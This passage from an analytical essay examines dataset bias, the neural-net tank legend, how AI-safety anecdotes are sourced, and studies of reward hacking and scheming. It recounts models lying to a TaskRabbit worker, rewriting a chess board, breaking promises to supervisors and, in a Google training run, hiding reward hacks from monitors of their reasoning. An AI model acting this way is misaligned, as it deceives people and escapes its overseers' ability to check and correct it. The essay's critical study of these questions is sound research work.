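Medical images still carry traces of where they were taken. Many researchers now use foundation models, which are trained on large collections of scans and then used for many tasks. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the output of such models can be used to predict where a brain scan was taken, and that the patients' measured characteristics do not explain this. The site can be detected even in a degraded version of the image. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) links the failure of brain-scan models on new collections to how they represent images from each collection.

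A trace in the output doesn't prove that a model relies on it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. Liu and He's result has the same limitation, because their network's only task was to name the collection. Better evidence comes from changing one thing in an image and keeping the rest the same. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), researchers removed the lesions. An answer that stays the same after that must depend on something else, such as the rest of the image or the wording of the question. Dartmouth Health describes models that could "predict" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or ate refried beans, although a knee is unlikely to show either.

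General-purpose models have the problem too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of misleading cue from image questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. The best of 15 models that accept images and text answered 37.1 percent of the resulting multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers had picked questions that caused trouble, so the score doesn't show how often such models fail in ordinary use, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Training on artificial examples of misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, including on types of cue that were not in the training.

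Remedies for medical images have a mixed record. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) cites earlier findings that scanner effects in brain images survived attempts to remove them, and that special methods for handling new sources of data rarely beat ordinary training in a fair comparison. But the 2026 review of foundation models reports that retraining tissue-slide models to withstand equipment differences made them more robust on average.

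### Whether the problem corrects itself

Branwen concludes that dataset bias is real but seldom serious. He argues that if it were common and serious, people could list many systems in use that it had made "entirely useless" and wouldn't need to cite a fifty-year-old fiction. The cases above partly support this. Most involve research systems, and most of the networks lost only some of their performance.

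But a system can do harm long before it is entirely useless, and people find these failures only if they look. Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked whether networks for reading X-rays worked on data from other hospitals. Even a careful check of performance may miss such failures. *Mask of truth* (2024) hid different parts of medical images and found that networks could use irrelevant regions. For glaucoma, the performance figures showed no sign of this.

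Some suspicious cues are harmless. Branwen discusses a skin cancer network that reportedly treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer. Dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them, so the ruler is informative as long as they keep doing so. Zech and colleagues describe a more worrying cue, the chest drain that patients with a collapsed lung often already have by the time they get an X-ray. A network that learned to look for the drain might score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

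Branwen also claims that dataset bias limits itself, because a system in use makes mistakes that become new training examples. This would work if somebody found the right answer each time and added it to the training data. With the drain, however, every treated patient adds another example in which the cue works, and the missed patients may never enter the data with the correct diagnosis. *Insect plant associations undermining computer vision recommendations*, a post on the forum of the wildlife-recording site iNaturalist, describes a similar loop. Many people upload poor phone photographs of a few distinctive species, others confirm the identifications, and the software trains on the confirmed sightings. It learns to associate a tiny orange blur on a plant with milkweed species. The confirmed labels may well be correct, so training on more of them can make the software rely more on the blur.

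## How well sourced the stories told in AI safety are

Yudkowsky told the tank story in 2008 while arguing against a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learn as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a machine with those values might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would read expressions better than any human, so it would not mistake a tiny picture of a smile for a real one.

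Yudkowsky answered with the tank story in a blog post, *Magical Categories* (2008). He wrote that he had seen several versions but had "never tracked down an original source", and that the parable "might or might not be fact". He used it to argue that labelled examples don't determine which concept a machine learns. A black-and-white picture with 256 points on each side has 65,536 points, so the number of possible pictures is

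N = 2^65,536

A concept such as "tank" gives a yes or no for every possible picture, so there are 2^N concepts. Labelling 100 pictures fixes the answer for those 100 and leaves

2^(N − 100)

concepts that fit the labels perfectly. In the story, "cloudy day" is one of them. Which concept the machine picks depends on how it learns, and it may not pick the one its programmers had in mind.

This argument doesn't depend on whether the army ever trained a network. Its weakness is that counting the concepts doesn't show which ones a real learning method favours. Critics of the post have since pointed out that current language models can distinguish a molecular smiley face from what Hibbard wanted. But Yudkowsky also considered a machine that has learned exactly what Hibbard means by a smile. While it is weak, it can only produce smiles by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire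 their faces into permanent smiles. Better recognition wouldn't prevent this, because it would be reward hacking.

### Whether to keep telling it

Fraser (1998) thought the story's truth didn't matter because the problem it illustrates is real. In his view, a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons is almost impossible to analyse, so nobody can tell whether it has memorised its examples or is "cheating" in some other way. He gave the example of investors who were wary of trusting stock-market networks with their money despite excellent early results.

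Branwen argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that people should stop telling the story, even as a "noble lie", because discussions of AI risk already contain too much fiction, such as the usual references to *The Terminator*. A legend isn't evidence of how common or serious dataset bias is. It also doesn't help people who build tools for diagnosing networks, because they need real failures to test their tools on.

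Branwen also worries that the story makes neural networks look like toys whose mistakes are visible and funny. Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail, are more troubling because a network can work flawlessly in normal conditions and still fail on them completely.

Branwen's main objection is that the story draws attention away from reward hacking. Sloppy data collection usually makes a system worse at the right task. If the objective is wrong, a better learning method makes the system more harmful because it pursues that objective more effectively. Collecting more representative data doesn't correct the objective.

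Fraser's defence works for a fable that everybody knows is a fable, and he did warn his readers that the story might be apocryphal. But such warnings get lost, as "the legend of" did between the two Dreyfus texts. Branwen's point about frequency is weaker, since a true story doesn't show how often the problem occurs either. Dietterich's insect classifier did learn to rely on the bubbles, but that doesn't show how many other classifiers do something similar. The complaint about reward hacking also fits Fraser's version better than Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky discusses reward hacking later in the same post.

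### Branwen's replacement examples

Branwen offers a long list of reward hacking cases to use instead of the tank story, and judging by the sources cited, many of them are far better documented. OpenAI described a boat-racing program that got points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled to keep hitting them and never finished the race. Paul Christiano and colleagues described in a 2017 paper a simulated robot arm whose reward came from a second network trained to predict human judgements. The arm moved to a spot between the camera and its goal, where it only looked as if it had arrived.

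A 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles around its destination. The reward paid for getting closer but charged nothing for moving away. Suppose one lap takes the bicycle 10 metres closer and then 10 metres further away again. With one point per metre of progress, it earns

10 − 0 = 10

points per lap, and it can ride as many laps as it likes. If moving away had cost as much as getting closer paid, a lap would have earned 10 − 10 = 0. This is an unusually good teaching example, because the reader can see the mistake in the reward and work out the behaviour that follows from it.

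Other well-sourced cases come from ordinary mistakes. Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated gripper to stack bricks and rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the top brick. It learned to knock the brick over, which also raises the bottom face. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on human ratings and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward before an overnight run. The worst-rated text now scored highest, so by morning the model was producing obscenities.

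Some of the cases are hearsay. Branwen credits one about a soccer robot to David Andre and Astro Teller, as told in a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and others. The robot got a reward for touching the ball, so it stood next to the ball and vibrated. The paper does contain the story, but Ng and his co-authors were retelling it secondhand.

The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan is open about passing on hearsay. He repeats three stories he heard from other researchers:

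- An agent was learning to navigate a room where penalties were common and rewards were hard to reach. It learned to leave the room at once, because that ended the episode with a score of zero.
- A simulated arm was supposed to reach a point above a table. It hit the table so hard that the table fell over, and the target landed next to the arm.
- A robot hand was supposed to hammer in a nail, and it punched the nail in instead. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, it picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

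Irpan says these are all second-hand accounts and he hasn't seen videos of any of them, but he finds them plausible from his own experience. They are probably true, though plenty of people who had trained neural networks found the tank story plausible for the same reason.

The weakest entries have only a single comment or post as their source. A commenter called iand675 is the source for the story of a NASA planning program meant to maximize the days of human survival from a Mars mission's supplies. Its best plan was to kill two-thirds of the crew and keep the rest alive as long as possible. Somebody posting as Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum and rewarding it for going fast without triggering its bumper sensors. The robot started driving in reverse, because it has no bumper on the back. This post counts as a primary source because it is a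 first-hand account, but it includes nothing a reader could check.

Even the best-documented cases show only that reward hacking happens, not how often. Branwen writes that objectives with little connection to what people really want are "far more common than serious dataset bias", but he doesn't count cases of either. The list can't show which is more common, because researchers are more likely to remember and repeat funny failures. The tank story has the same fault, and a robot that throws its hammer at a nail is at least as visible and funny as a network that recognises clouds.

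The line between the two problems isn't always clear either. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and got one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Branwen wonders whether this is really dataset bias, with the laboratory as the dataset. The circuit did what its designers asked for, but it relied on radio signals that might not be present in another room.

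### How new leprechauns form

In a 2016 paper, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME, their tool for explaining a classifier's answers, on a network they had trained to tell wolves from husky dogs using the snow in the background. They wrote that they had "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to see whether people would notice the problem. After seeing LIME's explanations, almost all of the people identified the snow as the cue, and their trust in the network dropped substantially.

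A year later, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk retold this as a story about a network that was supposed to tell dogs from wolves but had "learned incorrectly". Branwen noticed that the paper Nikolaychuk cited contradicted him. The experiment is real and easy to find, but the retelling turns it into an accident and makes it look like evidence that such mistakes happen by themselves, which the experiment couldn't show.

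The error in the US Air Force drone story of 2023 arose at an earlier stage. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's head of AI testing, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. He described a simulated drone that scored points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator for refusing permission. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. The society's published summary presented this as a simulation that had been run, and news organisations around the world repeated it.

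Within days, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. His story, like the tank story, has a military setting, a clever machine and a clear moral. But journalists could find Hamilton and question him soon after his talk, whereas nobody has identified the speaker whom Fredkin criticised in the early 1960s.

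### Branwen's debunkings

Branwen dismisses several other AI stories in *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, and two of these dismissals are too strong. In 2020, Twitter users found that the site's program for cropping photo previews often cut out Black people and kept white people. Branwen replies that users had picked striking examples, that Twitter said it had tested for this bias, and that larger trials with up to 100 pairs of photographs came out roughly even.

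In 2021, Kyra Yee and two colleagues at Twitter published a much larger test. They found a 4 percent departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8 percent departure in favour of women over men. The users' trials could easily have missed an effect that small. With 100 pairs and a perfectly fair program, the number of pairs in which the white person wins has a standard deviation of

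√(100 × ½ × ½) = 5

so a difference of about four pairs would look like chance. Branwen is right that the viral examples exaggerated the bias, but there was a bias.

The other story is about an Amazon program for rating job applicants. Branwen summarizes the claim as saying the program was biased "against women and in favor of lacrosse-playing men", and answers that Amazon never used it and stopped the research because it did no better than chance. The original report, by Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters in October 2018, supports part of Branwen's answer. Dastin's sources, who had worked on the project, said the program returned almost random results by the time Amazon closed it down. But they also said it had marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and that recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the program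 to evaluate candidates.

Lacrosse doesn't appear in the Reuters report. It comes from a different story that circulated in the same month. In that story, an employment lawyer described an unnamed company's résumé program that favoured people called Jared who had played lacrosse at school. Branwen merged the two stories while trying to correct one of them. Like Bossavit with IBM's institute, he is good at finding other people's errors but still passed on a garbled claim.

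### Anecdotes about scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises a newer set of stories, from research on AI "scheming", which means "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her trainers didn't work out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all his sessions with another chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

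One example from Summerfield and colleagues is the story that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied about being blind. The story's source is OpenAI's own system card for the model. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the site on the model's behalf, because the model couldn't browse the web. The full prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie. People who retell the story usually leave out these details.

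Percentages can mislead too if the definitions are loose. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a paper reporting that two models "often" cheated at chess by altering the state of the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games, but DeepSeek R1 did so in only 8 percent. The paper also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might just have been playing badly.

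One of the researchers whose work Summerfield and colleagues criticised agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need proper controls, but defended anecdotes as proof that something can happen. A single transcript is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its developers' rules. That seems right, provided the researchers report how they got the transcript. The same researcher also objected to the criticism of a study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. Summerfield and colleagues had written that its supplementary materials "admit" that the scenario pushed the models toward blackmail. The researcher replied that the study's team had made the artificial setting clear from the start.

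Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal risks, but they want researchers to establish whether the behaviour recurs. They use the analogy of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call could be a mistake or an attempt to cheat, and an observer can tell which only from the player's other calls.

### Measuring reward hacking

Two reports from 2026 do measure how often models misbehave, and both include a comparison. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models do what they believe will be rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. This is hard to test because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that only seeks a high score behaves just like one that does what its developers intended. The tank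 photographs had the same flaw, since the weather always differed between photographs with tanks and those without.

To separate the two, the researchers took saved versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then got a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used documents rather than putting the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

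| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than the 87 percent, because the late version broke its promise about that often even before it read the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 programming tests in which the disagreement was about coding style. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users and developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the disagreement was between two parties other than the grader. In a separate experiment, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised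 its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These were unfinished versions of an older model, and the trend varied from test to test, so the figures don't show how often a released model would break a promise. The paper also quotes some alarming passages from the models' reasoning, but labels them "cherry-picked" and bases its conclusions on the rates.

The other measurement is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent,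 and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anybody who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

If both of the last two figures describe the same hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks grew by a factor of

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the pressure taught the model to stop mentioning its hacks, though the evidence is only one small run and one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

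Both results support Branwen's worry about wrong objectives. In the o3 run, more training made the models more responsive to the grader, as Branwen would expect. More varied data may not help much either. Photographs of tanks in sunshine would expose a network that had learned to detect the weather, but a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well on any new example the grader marks. Google's result also shows that reward hacking can be much harder to notice than it was in the case of the boat that went in circles.

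Neither result shows that wrong objectives do more harm than bad data, because neither study measured the harm from bad data. Højmark and colleagues treat both as ways for a model to get the right answer for the wrong reason. They introduce reward-seeking as one such way, and one of their opening examples is Zech and colleagues' network, which learned to recognise the hospital instead of the pneumonia.
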